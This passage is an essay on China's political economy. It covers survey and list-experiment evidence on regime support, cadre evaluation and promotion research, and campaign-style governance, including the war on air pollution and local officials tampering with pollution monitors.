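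*Public Goods and Regime Support in Urban China* (Dickson, Landry and colleagues, 2016) compared cities and also found more support for the regime where public goods were better. Neither study assigned services at random, so well-run cities may be popular for other reasons. But the two studies found similar results with different designs, and in the Harvard surveys approval rose most among the people the new programmes were meant to help.

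People judge the government on more than their own material gains. The share who called local officials clean fell from 43% in 2009 to 35% in 2011, although incomes were rising fast. It reached 65% in 2016, after Xi's anti-corruption campaign had led to the arrest of more than 100,000 officials. *Economic Legitimation in a New Era* (2021) found that the state was falling short of public expectations on competition policy and pollution control. The political scientist Mayling Birney argues that unfair procedures, as well as disappointing results, feed discontent. A government could therefore lose support during a boom if people thought it unjust, and a reputation for fairness could help it keep some support during a slowdown.

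The surveys also support the distinction between disapproval and revolt. In a separate 2016 Harvard survey, people who thought their local air was bad rated the government lower on protecting the environment, but this alone did not make them more willing to protest. They were much more willing if they believed pollution had harmed their own or their family's health.

### Whether people answer honestly

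An approval rate of 93% invites suspicion, because people may not tell an interviewer what they think of a government that punishes dissent. Researchers can get round this with a list experiment. They randomly divide people into two groups and give one group three harmless statements. The other group gets the same three and a sensitive one, such as a statement of support for Xi. Each person says only how many statements they agree with, so nobody reveals their view of the sensitive one. The share who agree with it is

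average number with the sensitive statement − average number without it.

If the averages are 2.3 and 1.6, for example, 70% agree with the sensitive statement.

Hickel's *Support for government in China* collects the Chinese results. The earliest study, by Wenfang Tang, found trust in the national government only four percentage points lower than direct questions did. Later studies found much lower support. Li, Shi and Zhu put trust in national leaders at 62%, and Robinson and Tannenberg put confidence in the national government at 66%. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) found 77% support for the central government and 67% for local government.

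Carter, Carter and Schick ran online list experiments in June and November 2020, with about 2,000 people each. About 94% of respondents said they supported Xi when asked directly, but the list method lowered the estimate to 65–70%. Support for the view that China's system of government is the best was likewise more than 85% when asked directly and just over half with the list method. Carter and colleagues regard even the list estimates as upper limits, because people who worry about online surveillance may not trust the list either.

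These experiments make the 93% figure hard to accept as a measure of sincere support, but they are less precise than they look. With 1,000 people in each group and answers that typically vary by about one statement, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, so the differences between most of the later studies are unimportant. People who are neutral about Xi count as not supporting him, so 65–70% support doesn't mean that the rest oppose him. The timing of the 2020 survey also favoured Xi, because China was containing COVID-19 while other countries were failing to.

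Dishonest answers are a bigger problem for the level of support in the Harvard surveys than for the trend. If people overstated their satisfaction by the same amount every year, the rise in satisfaction with township government from 44% to 70% would still be real. Fear could explain the rise only if it had inflated answers by another 26 points over 13 years, and had grown most among the people who were gaining most from new services. Fear is a better explanation for part of the central government's lead over local government, since criticising a township clerk is safer than criticising Xi. The lead was about 20 points in the 2016 Harvard survey but only ten in Nicholson and Huang's list experiment.

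Carter and colleagues also tried to separate legitimacy from fear. They asked people who said they wouldn't protest whether their reason was support for the government's policies or fear of the consequences. Only 8% chose fear, but in the list experiment nearly 40% of respondents agreed that fear kept them from protesting. China resembles both imaginary countries, with many people who accept the government and many who are afraid to oppose it. An explanation of its stability based on only one of these groups leaves out at least tens of millions of people.

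### The charge of circularity

Performance legitimacy can easily become a circular explanation. It holds that the party is still in power because people think it has governed well, but this explains nothing if the only evidence of their approval is that the party is still in power. By that standard, a government would count as legitimate even if its people were angry but powerless to remove it.

Zhao's broad definition adds to the problem. If economic growth, the moral conduct of officials and nationalism all count as performance, a defender of the theory can nearly always find something that the government was doing well. A defender can also appeal to the other two grounds of legitimacy when performance was poor. According to The Politic's summary of his 2009 article, Zhao thinks the party kept a high level of legitimacy under Mao despite economic disaster, because people believed in its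 ideology. That may be true, but it needs evidence of what people believed at the time. Without that evidence, a defender could attribute the party's survival to ideology whatever the actual cause.

Surveys partly answer the charge because they measure approval separately from survival. They could have shown that approval was unrelated to clinics or roads, but they did not. This confirms only that results produce approval. The theory also holds that approval keeps the party in power, and high approval can't establish that. Zhao makes the same objection to scholars who infer from surveys that China is stable. He notes that a democratic government's approval can fall below 20% without endangering the political system, whereas a marked fall in China could set off an upheaval or even a revolution.

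That forecast is at least testable. In 2012 Zhao listed several reasons why a revolution was not imminent, including fast growth and the custom of replacing leaders after two five-year terms. Since then growth has slowed, house prices have fallen, Xi has begun a third term and zero-COVID has ended in mass deaths, yet no revolution has followed. This counts against the strongest version of the argument, in which any broken promise produces an immediate crisis. It counts less against a weaker version, in which only a large fall in approval is dangerous, because incomes have kept rising and approval may not have fallen far. The Harvard series ended in 2016, before most of these shocks, so it can't show how far approval has fallen since. To test the weaker version, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a fall should cause trouble, and measure approval in a way that lets people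 answer safely.

### What performance legitimacy predicts

A ruler who wants credit for results will care about more than how much good a policy does. People must also notice the benefit and attribute it to the right government. In a rough formula, the approval that the central leadership gains from a policy is

benefit × share of people who notice it × share of those who credit the centre.

Suppose a railway is worth 10 to the country, 90% of people notice it, and half of those credit Beijing. The leadership gains 4.5 in political credit. Suppose also that a reserve of medical supplies is worth 20, but only 5% of people know about it and 80% of those credit Beijing. The leadership gains only 0.8 from the reserve, so it would choose the railway even though the reserve does twice as much good.

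The other explanations don't predict this preference. In the original selectorate theory, a leader with a small coalition gains little from public credit. A leader who fears unrest should concentrate on people who can organise, and may prefer to pay them quietly so that others don't copy them. Performance legitimacy predicts numerical targets and public announcements of success. It therefore explains why the party promised to lift every registered poor person over a fixed line by 2020, and why officials paid more attention to COVID-19 case numbers than to vaccinating people over 80. Visibly cleaner air would earn credit in the same way.

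The evidence that the centre gets the credit is weaker. The Harvard surveys show that Chinese people rate the central government above local government, the reverse of the usual pattern in the United States. But Dickson and colleagues found that better public goods raised support for local government more than for the centre. In the Harvard data, poorer rural people's rating of the central government rose by only 0.04 points, while their rating of the township rose by 0.76. The centre had less room to improve because its ratings were already high. Its spending may have preserved support it would otherwise have lost, but neither study can show this.

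Performance legitimacy explains why China's leaders want visible successes better than it explains which ones they choose. Rural pensions are a harder case for the theory, because every pensioner can see exactly how much the state pays and the leadership could easily claim the credit for an increase. Adding 100 yuan a month would cost about 216 billion yuan a year, or 0.15% of GDP, but the leadership has kept to much smaller increases. Zhao's point about rising expectations suggests one reason, since a generous increase this year would lead pensioners to expect another next year, whereas people don't expect the state to build the same railway again. But the poverty campaign also raised expectations, and the leadership went ahead with it.

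## How officials are evaluated and promoted

China's leaders rely on officials far from Beijing to deliver public goods. The party-state directs these officials partly through cadre evaluation, in which superiors score them against set targets and can use the results in deciding promotion and punishment. This system explains how public goods are provided once leaders want them, but not why leaders want them, because it can serve very different goals. Superiors have used the same kind of score sheet to reward officials for reducing poverty and for enforcing birth limits that many families resisted, and a ruler who cared nothing for public welfare could use it to collect more grain.

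### How a national goal becomes a local target

China has four main levels of local government: provinces, prefectures (usually a large city and the counties around it), counties and townships. The party committee at each level appoints and evaluates the leaders of the level below. Until 1984, each committee controlled appointments two levels down, according to *Meritocracy or Patronage?* (Su and Tao, 2024). A county leader now answers mainly to the prefecture, and Beijing has to work through several layers of officials with their own priorities.

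Each level of government turns the goals it receives into targets for the level below. Local leaders sign target contracts, which list the results they agree to deliver in the coming year. Hard targets are numbers that superiors check and weight heavily, such as economic growth. Soft targets are vaguer or carry few points. Officials earn no credit for meeting a veto target, but missing one cancels the credit for everything else they have achieved.

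Su and Tao reproduce the sheet that Laiwu, a district in the eastern province of Shandong, used to score township leaders in 2017. It divided 1,000 points among 38 items, including these:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Party work, including discipline, propaganda and handling complaints | 230 |
| Attracting businesses and investment | 100 |
| Construction projects | 100 |
| Government revenue | 80 |
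| Safety of food and farm produce | 50 |
| Targeted poverty reduction | 40 |
| Saving energy and protecting the environment | 40 |
| Health services | 10 |
| Education | 10 |

A township leader in Laiwu could thus earn ten times as many points by attracting investors as by improving clinics. But the sheet had eight veto targets, covering birth limits, workplace safety, public security, energy use, food safety, pollution, financial burdens on farmers and deaths in large fires. Several of these protect the public, and the penalty for failing any one of them was larger than the value of the heaviest scored item.

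Other places weighted their targets differently. In 2006 Wenzhou, a rich coastal city, scored its county leaders out of 100 points. Economic results counted for 52 points, including nine for GDP and nine for revenue, while public health counted for five. Poorer areas often put more weight on immediate tasks such as building terraces and dealing with farmers' petitions. Numerical scoring is most common in townships and less common at higher levels, and Su and Tao found no evidence of it for provincial leaders.

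### A county secretary's choice

Suppose a county party secretary has 100 million yuan to spend on three targets. Growth is a hard target that earns four points for every 10 million yuan spent on it. The environment is a soft target that earns one point for the same amount. Workplace safety is a veto target, so more than ten deaths in a year would reduce the whole score to zero.

The secretary will spend nothing on the environment, because growth always earns more. He still has to divide the money between growth and safety. His expected score is

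(1 − chance of exceeding the death limit) × points for growth.

With invented figures for the risk, the choice looks like this:

| Spent on safety | Chance of exceeding the limit | Points for growth | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 40 | 24.0 |
| 20 million yuan | 10% | 32 | 28.8 |
| 40 million yuan | 5% | 24 | 22.8 |

The county secretary does best by spending 20 million yuan on safety and 80 million on growth, however much residents would value cleaner air. If his superiors made the environment a second veto target with the same risks, he would do better to spend 20 million yuan on each veto target and 60 million on growth. His expected score would then be 0.9 × 0.9 × 24, or 19.4, compared with 0.9 × 0.6 × 32, or 17.3, if he still neglected the environment. The county would get cleaner air even though neither the secretary's preferences nor the residents' had changed.

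Officials care about their scores partly because many people of the same rank compete for a few higher posts. The party has to fill those posts anyway, so a leader who awards them for results gets public goods at little extra cost. This would lower the price of public goods (p), much as land sales do for railways. But a leader may also need the posts to reward loyal supporters, and he can't give the same post to both a mediocre loyalist and a talented official he doesn't know. How much the competition lowers p therefore depends on whether results lead to promotion.

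### Do results lead to promotion?

Many economists have described Chinese politics as a promotion tournament. Provinces have similar governments and responsibilities, so superiors can compare their growth rates and promote the leaders of the fastest-growing ones. If officials expect this, they will all try to make their economies grow.

The best-known evidence comes from *Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005), which found that provincial leaders with better economic results between 1979 and 1995 were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. But in 2010 Tao and colleagues corrected errors in the data, extended the period to 2002 and found no effect of growth.

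Su and Tao later followed all provincial party secretaries and governors from 1978 to 2020, with about 2,600 yearly observations. About 11% of these leaders were promoted in a typical year. Leaders whose provinces had outgrown the rest of the country by one standard deviation, a fairly typical gap between provinces, were 0.3 percentage points less likely to be promoted. The margin of error is nearly two points either way, so growth could have raised the chance of promotion by as much as 1.5 points, or about a seventh. The study is good evidence against a tournament in which growth decides most promotions, but it doesn't rule out a small reward for growth.

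Having worked with the country's top leader mattered much more, raising a provincial leader's chance of promotion by about 7.5 percentage points. That figure could be misleading if able people both win promotion and attract powerful friends, so Su and Tao also compared the same officials before and after the top leader changed. An official who had once worked with Hu Jintao, for example, gained a tie to the top leader when Hu succeeded Jiang Zemin, without becoming any more capable. In this comparison, a tie raised the chance of promotion by 17.5 points, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 points.

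Su and Tao report that Shih, Adolph and Liu (2012) had found a similar pattern nearer the top. Shih and colleagues ranked members of the Central Committees elected between 1982 and 2002 by the votes they received, which top leaders can influence. In 2002, members with ties to Deng Xiaoping ranked 14 percentile points above the average, although Deng had died five years earlier. Members who had risen through the Communist Youth League, Hu Jintao's base, had an advantage of seven points. Growth in GDP or government revenue had no effect on rank.

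Fisman and colleagues (2020) found that sharing a hometown or college with a Politburo member made a Central Committee member 5–9 percentage points less likely to join the Politburo. They compared people from the same places and colleges to avoid mistaking the advantages of a good university for favouritism. Their data include committees under Mao, who was unusually hostile to factions, which may partly explain why their result differs from studies that find connections help.

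Francois, Trebbi and Xiao (2020) suggest in *Factions in Nondemocracies* that connections might also fail to help at times because factions block each other. They found that members of the Youth League group and of Jiang's Shanghai group had better chances of promotion than unaffiliated politicians, but that one group rarely held both of the top two posts in a province. In their model, two leaders from the same faction supply fewer public goods and take more private benefits, so politicians from other factions try to keep them from governing together. The rivalry may therefore benefit people outside the elite, even though each faction pursues only its own interests. When the paper's simulation gave the supreme leader more influence, these checks weakened and the economy did worse.

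The case for promotion by results is stronger at lower levels of government. Landry, Lü and Duan (2018) studied provincial, prefecture and county leaders between 1999 and 2007, measuring performance by growth in GDP and government revenue. According to Su and Tao, the study found that good results helped county leaders but not prefecture leaders, and that provincial party secretaries with good results did worse. Personal ties helped both provincial and county party secretaries.

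Other researchers had reported that growth helped prefecture leaders win promotion too. Wiebe, in *Essays in Chinese political economy* (2020), found no such effect, whichever definition of promotion or measure of growth he used. He then reanalysed five earlier papers and concluded that their evidence for prefecture leaders did not hold up under reasonable changes in method. Yao and Zhang had found that good economic performance helped leaders over 51, but Su and Tao note that this effect disappeared when Wiebe dropped two minor control variables.

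Wiebe did find some evidence that growth helps county leaders get promoted. That would be enough to give the tournament a role in China's growth, since county leaders run much of the local economy and some of the best would rise to higher posts. But in a discussion of *Replicating the literature on meritocratic promotion in China* (2021), he acknowledged that this evidence is only a correlation. Growth may help a county leader's career even if the hope of promotion did not cause that growth.

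The difference between levels would make sense for a leader with a small coalition. A provincial secretary may soon join the Politburo, where disloyalty is dangerous, while a county magistrate is no threat to Xi. Su and Tao draw on a theory by Egorov and Sonin in which talented people are harder to keep loyal because rivals make them better offers. They report that 44% of provincial leaders with ties to the top leader had a university-level education, compared with 57% of those without such ties. This is weak evidence that top leaders preferred less able people, since many of Deng's old comrades came from a generation with few graduates.

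However, Su and Tao believe that patronage extends below the provincial level. County leaders also need allies, because their colleagues and subordinates vote in their annual assessments. If local leaders promote friends to protect themselves, the competition for results may be weak in counties as well.

### Punishment may matter more than promotion

The party's rules are also evidence against a simple promotion tournament. A leader's annual rating depends on five qualities: virtue, ability, diligence, achievement and integrity. Colleagues and subordinates vote on each, and the higher-level party committee makes the final judgment. The scored targets count toward only one of these qualities. No party regulation on appointments requires a high rating for promotion, and officials in the party's Central Organization Department have admitted that they largely disregard the ratings when choosing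 provincial leaders.

In March 2018 Cangxi County in Sichuan published the achievements of ten officials it wanted to put in charge of townships. Only one of the ten had a top rating to cite. In the north-western province of Gansu, 98.9% of the 2,038 leading officials assessed in 2021 were rated "excellent" or "competent". Superiors can't learn much about whom to promote from ratings that almost everyone passes.

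Very bad ratings have clearer consequences. Officials may lose their posts if more than a third of voters judge them incompetent, and they can't become candidates for higher posts if they get too few favourable votes. Evaluation is therefore probably better at enforcing a minimum than at finding the best people. It suits tasks with a clear threshold, such as lifting every registered household over the poverty line, but is less useful when superiors want the best possible hospital and can't say in advance what that would be.

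Officials also have reasons other than promotion to pursue growth. A 1994 tax reform moved revenue from local governments to Beijing, and local governments could make up the loss through growth. As Wiebe notes, this could explain officials' enthusiasm for investment without a promotion tournament. Revenue is a much weaker motive for providing services such as rural health care, which cost money now and bring in little tax.

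### What targets do to honesty

Targets give officials a reason to lie as well as to work. The secretary in the example has earned 32 points for growth, and ten people have died in accidents. If he reports an eleventh death, he loses all 32 points. Suppose that superiors who discovered a concealed death would take away the 32 points and also impose a punishment as bad as losing another 96. He gains by hiding the death if

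chance of discovery × (32 + 96) < 32,

which means a chance below 25%. Reporting the eighth death would have cost him nothing. Under this kind of veto, officials have most to gain from concealment when the true number is just over the limit. A cluster of counties reporting exactly ten deaths would therefore be a warning sign, and a fall in reported deaths after the introduction of a limit would be poor evidence that workplaces had become safer. A graduated penalty would reduce the temptation, because one more death would cost only a few points, but it would also weaken the pressure to prevent that death.

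Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang found direct evidence that mayors misreported how well they enforced the one-child policy. The results mayors reported predicted promotion, but a measure they could not manipulate did not. The researchers argue that the government meant to reward ability but underestimated how much officials could distort the figures. If they are right, the party may have promoted people who were good at reporting success, believing that they had achieved it.

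Growth figures are also open to manipulation, because the data often come from departments that work under the leader being evaluated, and nobody independent checks them. Su and Tao cite two 2021 studies that document systematic falsification of local GDP. The same conflict of interest produced the inflated harvest reports of 1959, with far worse consequences.

False figures also make the promotion studies harder to interpret. If reporting fast growth helps a county leader get promoted, superiors may be rewarding real growth or exaggerated figures. If it doesn't help a provincial leader, one reason may be that Beijing doesn't trust the number. The safest evidence of what the party-state has provided comes from results that local officials can't easily invent, such as a working railway, or from surveys they don't control.

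### Evaluation under Xi

Xi's leadership revised the rules on appointments in 2014 and 2019 and issued a new regulation on assessment in 2019. Under the assessment regulation, superiors should not judge officials only by their region's GDP or growth ranking, or rely only on colleagues' votes or opinion polls. They should consider a broader range of factors, including the costs of development and how people feel about it, which gives them more discretion.

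The move away from growth began before Xi. Under Hu Jintao, rules issued in 2006 and 2009 added income per person and other social measures, though growth and revenue remained prominent. The veto targets that Su and Tao describe from 2006 mainly concerned birth limits, public security and workplace safety, whereas Laiwu's list in 2017 also included pollution, energy use and food safety. The two sets of targets come from different places, so they can't establish a national trend, but they suggest that some officials now risk their careers if they neglect any of a wider range of public goods.

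Economic growth still counts in officials' evaluations. In Gansu's 2021 assessment, the officials rated "excellent" came mainly from places with strong economies, and the province planned a special assessment of how well city leaders attracted investment. Wiebe found that what got prefecture leaders promoted did not change after Xi's anti-corruption campaign began in 2012. For provincial leaders under Xi, Su and Tao again find no clear effect of growth, but their estimate is so imprecise that the true effect on the chance of promotion could be anything from a fall of about 4.5 percentage points to a rise of about eight. A work tie with Xi raised that chance by about 11 points. The new appointment rules call for talent "from all corners of the world", yet many members of the Politburo chosen in 2022 had worked with Xi in the coastal provinces of Fujian and Zhejiang.

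More vetoes and tougher discipline could make officials too cautious. Suppose a new project would earn the county secretary five points but carry a 20% risk of an accident or investigation that wiped out the 32 points he already had. The expected loss of 6.4 points is larger than the gain, so he skips the project, even if it would greatly help the county. The party seems to worry about such passivity. When it introduced the 2019 assessment rules, a spokesperson said they should keep officials "on duty and in an active, motivated state" and discourage the attitude that someone with no hope of promotion need not try.

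Adding more targets might not reduce this caution, because an official can complete every task on a score sheet and still avoid trying anything that superiors haven't asked for. In 2019 the party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, criticised local governments for relying too heavily on numerical tasks, which had multiplied on these sheets.

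## Campaigns and the war on pollution

Score sheets steer officials from year to year, but they work slowly, and officials learn to adapt to them. When China's leaders want quick results on one problem, they often turn to campaign-style governance, suspending normal bureaucratic routine to mobilise officials around one goal for a limited time. Zero-COVID, the 2013–2020 poverty drive and the "war on pollution" that followed the smog of January 2013 all relied on it. Pollution is a good case study because researchers can use satellites to check what officials report.

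Under routine regulation, an environmental bureau sets an emissions limit, inspects factories, fines the ones that exceed it and does the same the next year. In a campaign, the same bureau may close a whole industrial park within days, including the factories that met the limit.

### Why a distant government turns to campaigns

In *Campaign-Style Mobilization as a Mechanism of Governance in China*, Zhou traces campaigns to mistrust between rulers and their officials, and illustrates this with a panic in 1768 over rumours that sorcerers were stealing people's souls. Local officials correctly judged that the cases were isolated, but they didn't know whether to report them, because a report might look like a false alarm and silence like a cover-up. The emperor suspected a hidden rebellion and ordered officials at every level to hunt for its leaders. They abandoned their own judgement and obeyed.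 By November it was clear there was no conspiracy, so the emperor called off the hunt and punished some senior officials as scapegoats.

The emperor's difficulty was that he couldn't tell an honest report from a dishonest one. China's present leaders have a similar problem with a mayor who protects a polluting steel mill. The mayor will enforce the rules against the mill if

chance of getting caught × penalty > what he gains by protecting it.

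Suppose the mill's taxes and jobs are worth 10 to the local official and the penalty for protecting it is 40. He enforces the rules only if the chance of getting caught is above 25%. In normal times it may be 10%, because inspectors have thousands of factories to check. In a campaign, Beijing sends special teams and treats disobedience as disloyalty. If the chance rises to 50% and the penalty to 80, the expected penalty is 40, which is more than the mill is worth to him, so he shuts it. Once the teams move on to another problem, the chance and the penalty fall back to their old levels and the mill can reopen.

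Zhou explains that leaders usually let the pressure ease because officials overreact to whatever they think their superiors want, and some use a campaign to settle scores. Frequent campaigns also become a kind of routine, and officials take them less seriously.

The party's organisation makes campaigns easier to run, since party committees stand above the separate government departments and can order them all to work on the same task. The habit predates the People's Republic. Heilmann and Perry, in *Embracing Uncertainty*, argue that nearly three decades of guerrilla war taught the party to set goals at the top, let local leaders improvise, and avoid binding itself with fixed rules. They add that supervision of local leaders remained "sketchy and episodic", which makes campaigns useful.

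Deng Xiaoping announced in 1978 that the party would "rely on the masses, but … not launch campaigns". But Perry writes in *From Mass Campaigns to Managed Campaigns* that the party kept using them for birth control, for emergencies such as SARS and for rural development. These "managed campaigns" draw on a wider range of methods than Mao's did, but Perry thinks they still often disregard what the people they are meant to help want.

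### From neglect to a war on pollution

According to eNCA's *China has slashed air pollution, but the 'war' isn't over*, China's air deteriorated sharply by the 2000s as the economy grew and burned more coal. It was worst in winter, when cold weather trapped pollutants near the ground. City leaders had been evaluated partly on environmental results since 2005, but over that decade spending on the environment harmed mayors' careers.

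The most dangerous common pollutant is PM2.5, particles small enough to pass from the lungs into the blood. The American embassy in Beijing had published hourly PM2.5 readings since 2008. On 12 January 2013 its monitor recorded an air quality index above 700, on a scale that normally stops at 500. That month 74 Chinese cities also began to publish their own PM2.5 readings in real time, so residents no longer depended on a foreign embassy to know that the haze was pollution. Public criticism reached a new high that year, according to *China's air quality policies have swiftly reduced pollution, improved life expectancy* (2025), from the University of Chicago's Air Quality Life Index (AQLI).

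In September 2013 the cabinet issued an action plan with targets for 2017. PM2.5 had to fall by about 25% in the region around Beijing, 20% around Shanghai and 15% in the Pearl River Delta. Beijing's yearly average had to fall to about 60 micrograms per cubic metre. Cities elsewhere had to cut PM10, a category that includes larger particles, by at least 10%. The plan restricted coal, steel and cement, and promoted equipment that removes pollutants from smoke. In March 2014, at the national legislature, Premier Li Keqiang declared "war" on pollution.

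### Closed factories and cold homes

In February 2015 the environment ministry summoned the mayor of Linyi, a city in Shandong, after inspectors had found major violations at 13 of its 15 largest companies. Five days later the city ordered 57 large factories to stop work. Another 412 factories had to reduce output. Van der Kamp recounts in *Clean Air at What Cost?* that officials cut off the electricity to an entire industrial park at midnight, although regulators had certified some of its factories as compliant. PM2.5 fell by 25% between January and May, though some of that drop may be seasonal, since northern Chinese air is usually cleaner in May than in January. A senior local official later estimated that the measures had eliminated 60,000 jobs and caused firms to default on 100 billion yuan of loans. The city lifted the shutdown order after a few months because of the debts.

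Linyi was an extreme case of a common method. Between 2010 and 2015, thousands of factories in 11 industries across 269 of China's 287 prefecture-level cities had to halt or cut production. Van der Kamp finds that these measures reduced pollution more than conventional regulation did.

In *Blunt Force Regulation and Bureaucratic Control*, van der Kamp (2023) argues that Beijing closes factories, even compliant ones, instead of enforcing emissions limits because it can verify a closure much more easily than an emissions level. To check whether a factory is filtering its smoke, an inspector has to visit often and understand the equipment, whereas anyone can see whether the factory is running. Van der Kamp concludes that the closures are meant more to frighten officials into obeying Beijing than to frighten polluters into obeying the law.

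The method gives firms little reason to invest in cleaner equipment, because a clean factory may close along with the dirty ones. Van der Kamp also reports that pollution returned to its earlier level months after central inspectors visited, which is consistent with the steel mill example.

Judging officials by one visible action caused another problem in the winter of 2017. The government wanted households in 28 northern cities to replace coal stoves with gas or electric heating, and it checked whether the coal was gone. Some local officials banned coal before the gas supply was ready, leaving homes and even schools without heat. In December the environment ministry told cities to let people without a working alternative burn coal again.

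### Tampering with the monitors

Pollution targets gave officials a reason to falsify readings, just as growth targets had for GDP. China therefore replaced manual reporting with automatic monitors that send their readings directly to the central government. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) used the change to estimate how much pollution cities had been hiding. They compared reported PM10 at 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after each station became automatic. The air was unlikely to change overnight, so a sudden jump should reflect better reporting.

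Reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately after monitoring was automated and stayed higher. A rise from 100 to 135 means the old figures had missed about a quarter of the pollution. Some of the gap may have been honest error, since manual measurement is less precise. A chart of the results from the American Economic Association shows higher readings in over 70% of the cities and a statistically clear rise in 33 of them, which suggests that the problem was widespread but not universal. People also searched online more often for face masks and air filters after the change. They had apparently been protecting themselves too little because they believed the official numbers.

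Officials also interfered with automatic monitors. Some sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. After a series of scandals, China made tampering a crime, according to Caixin Global's *Nation Criminalizes Tampering with Air Pollution Data* (2016). The central government also took control of the stations from the cities and hired six private companies to run them from 2016.

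Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities then gave business to the companies that were monitoring them. Before the reform, a city had a 12.5% chance of awarding a contract to the company that would later run its stations. Afterwards, the chance rose by 16.6 percentage points. The increase occurred only in cities whose leaders were young enough for another promotion. Once a city had signed such a contract, its stations reported cleaner air, but satellites detected no improvement. Fisman and colleagues estimate that in these cities collusion undid 65% to 130% of what the reform had achieved.

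The collusion affected air quality as well as the reported figures. Officials took less action against polluters within 15 kilometres of a monitoring station and more against those farther away, which tended to be smaller and less polluting. When monitors colluded with officials, mayors no longer had to confront the big factories whose smoke reached the sensors.

### How much cleaner the air is

The kinds of misreporting described in these studies bias the official record in opposite directions. A city's true improvement since automation is larger than recorded if it under-reported pollution beforehand, and smaller if it tampered with the newer monitors. The table gives yearly averages for PM2.5 in micrograms per cubic metre. The national and Beijing figures come from Caixin Global's *China tightens air quality standards for first time in 14 years* (2026). The population-weighted figures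 come from a study by Clean Air Asia and Peking University, reported by 田 (2026) in *《中国空气质量改善的健康效应评估2026》发布*.

| | 2013 | 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| National average | 68 | 28 | 59% |
| National average, weighted by population | 64.4 | 27.4 | 57% |
| Beijing | 89.5 | 27 | 70% |

EPIC's *China's air quality policies have swiftly reduced pollution, improved life expectancy* reports a smaller fall of 41% between 2013 and 2022, based mainly on satellite data. The two sets of figures cover different years, and the monitoring stations are mostly in cities, where the air was worst and had the most room to improve. But Fisman and colleagues also found that after an initial drop in 2016, satellite readings stayed flat while the stations reported further progress, so tampering probably explains some of the difference. Even the fall measured by satellite is very large, and it accounts for all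 of the worldwide decline in particle pollution over the period.

EPIC, the institute that publishes the Air Quality Life Index, estimates that the average Chinese person will live two years longer if the improvement lasts. A later update put the gain since 2014 at 1.8 years. EPIC assumes that long-term exposure to each 10 micrograms of PM2.5 takes roughly one year off a person's life, so two years corresponds to a fall of about 20 micrograms. Applying the same rule to the official national figures would give four years. The Peking University study gives a more cautious estimate, that adults' health risk from long-term exposure fell by 27%, less than half as much as the pollution itself. Many health models produce this pattern because they treat the first few micrograms as the most harmful. If these models are right, China has gained less so far than a constant rate implies, and has more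 to gain from the cuts that remain.

Progress has slowed recently. Particle pollution rose by 3% in 2023, its first increase since 2014, and was still more than five times the WHO guideline, according to AQLI's *China factsheet* (2025). In the first half of 2026 the share of days with good air in provincial capitals fell from 83.1% to 81.4%, and *China H1 2026 Air quality review* (2026), by the research group CREA, found that air quality had worsened in 16 of the capitals and improved in 15. China lowered its yearly PM2.5 limit from 35 micrograms per cubic metre to 30 in 2026 and will lower it to 25 in 2031. CREA estimates that meeting the 2031 limit in every city would prevent about 300,000 deaths a year.

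But national pollution has not returned to its old level, although local pollution did in some places after the inspectors left. This is partly because Beijing kept renewing the effort. It has carried out three national clean-air plans since 2013, and People's Daily Online's *China drafting new action plan for sustained air quality improvement* (2026) reports that officials are preparing another. Some of the money also went into equipment. A factory that closes for an inspection can reopen the next month, but a scrubber installed to clean a power station's smoke is still there after the inspectors leave, although someone has to make sure that the operator keeps it switched on.

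### What happens when citizens complain

Beijing can also learn about polluters from the people who live near them. In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) ran a nationwide experiment on firms that had broken emissions standards. They randomly assigned which firms citizens would complain about publicly, in social media posts to the regulator, and which they would complain about in private messages to it. Public complaints substantially reduced violations and emissions, while private complaints with similar information had much less effect.

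The difference suggests that regulators were responding to the audience. The researchers tested this by adding "likes" and "shares" to some of the posts. The more visible posts were 40% more likely to get a written reply and 65% more likely to lead to an on-site inspection, according to *Does Citizen Participation Affect Environmental Governance in China?*, a summary from SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford.

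Buntaine and colleagues varied the share of firms that attracted complaints in each prefecture to test whether regulators had only moved their attention from one polluter to another. Firms without complaints did not pollute more where complaints were common, so total pollution fell. This result is stronger evidence than the earlier experiments on officials' replies to letters, because somebody had to bear the cost of reducing emissions.

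### Whether leaders cleaned the air for themselves

Clean air, like epidemic control, is a public good that private rewards can't fully replace. Air purifiers protect a Politburo member indoors, but he still breathes Beijing's air when he goes outside. Selectorate theory can therefore explain why even a government with a tiny coalition would clean the air to some extent.

Some of the evidence fits this account. The 2013 plan set its strictest regional target for the area around Beijing, and the capital's PM2.5 has since fallen by about 62 micrograms per cubic metre, compared with 40 nationally. In the winter of 2017, villagers went cold partly so that the capital could have cleaner air. But Beijing also began with dirtier air than most places, and a government that cared about everyone equally would also have started where many people were breathing the most polluted air.

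Shared exposure explains the national effort less convincingly. Linyi is more than 500 kilometres from Beijing, and closing its factories did little to clean the air Politburo members breathed. Leaders who wanted clean air only for themselves could have concentrated on the capital and the provinces upwind of it.

The timing suggests that publicity prompted the change in policy. Leaders had been breathing bad air for years before 2013, and they changed policy when anyone with a phone could look up the readings. They may also have learned from the readings about their own health, but the public could now see the government's failure. Performance legitimacy would explain both this response and the numerical targets. It may also help explain why ozone has been a harder problem. Ozone is invisible, and China Daily's *Ozone pollution still a big hurdle to better air quality* (2026) reports that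 its upward trend only began to ease in 2021–25. But the chemistry is also difficult, because cutting one of the gases that form ozone can sometimes raise ozone levels in cities.

Fear of unrest played a part, but leaders feared some groups' anger more than others'. Van der Kamp notes that pollution had brought wealthy, well-connected city residents out in protest, and that leaders were reluctant to repress them. The closures put thousands of people out of work at the same time and gave them a common grievance. In one northern county, a township lost 90% of its tax revenue and over half of local jobs because of measures against the cement industry, yet the workers went home or looked for work elsewhere. The government seems to have judged, correctly, that controlling the workers would be easier than ignoring the residents.

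### Sulphur and carbon from the same coal

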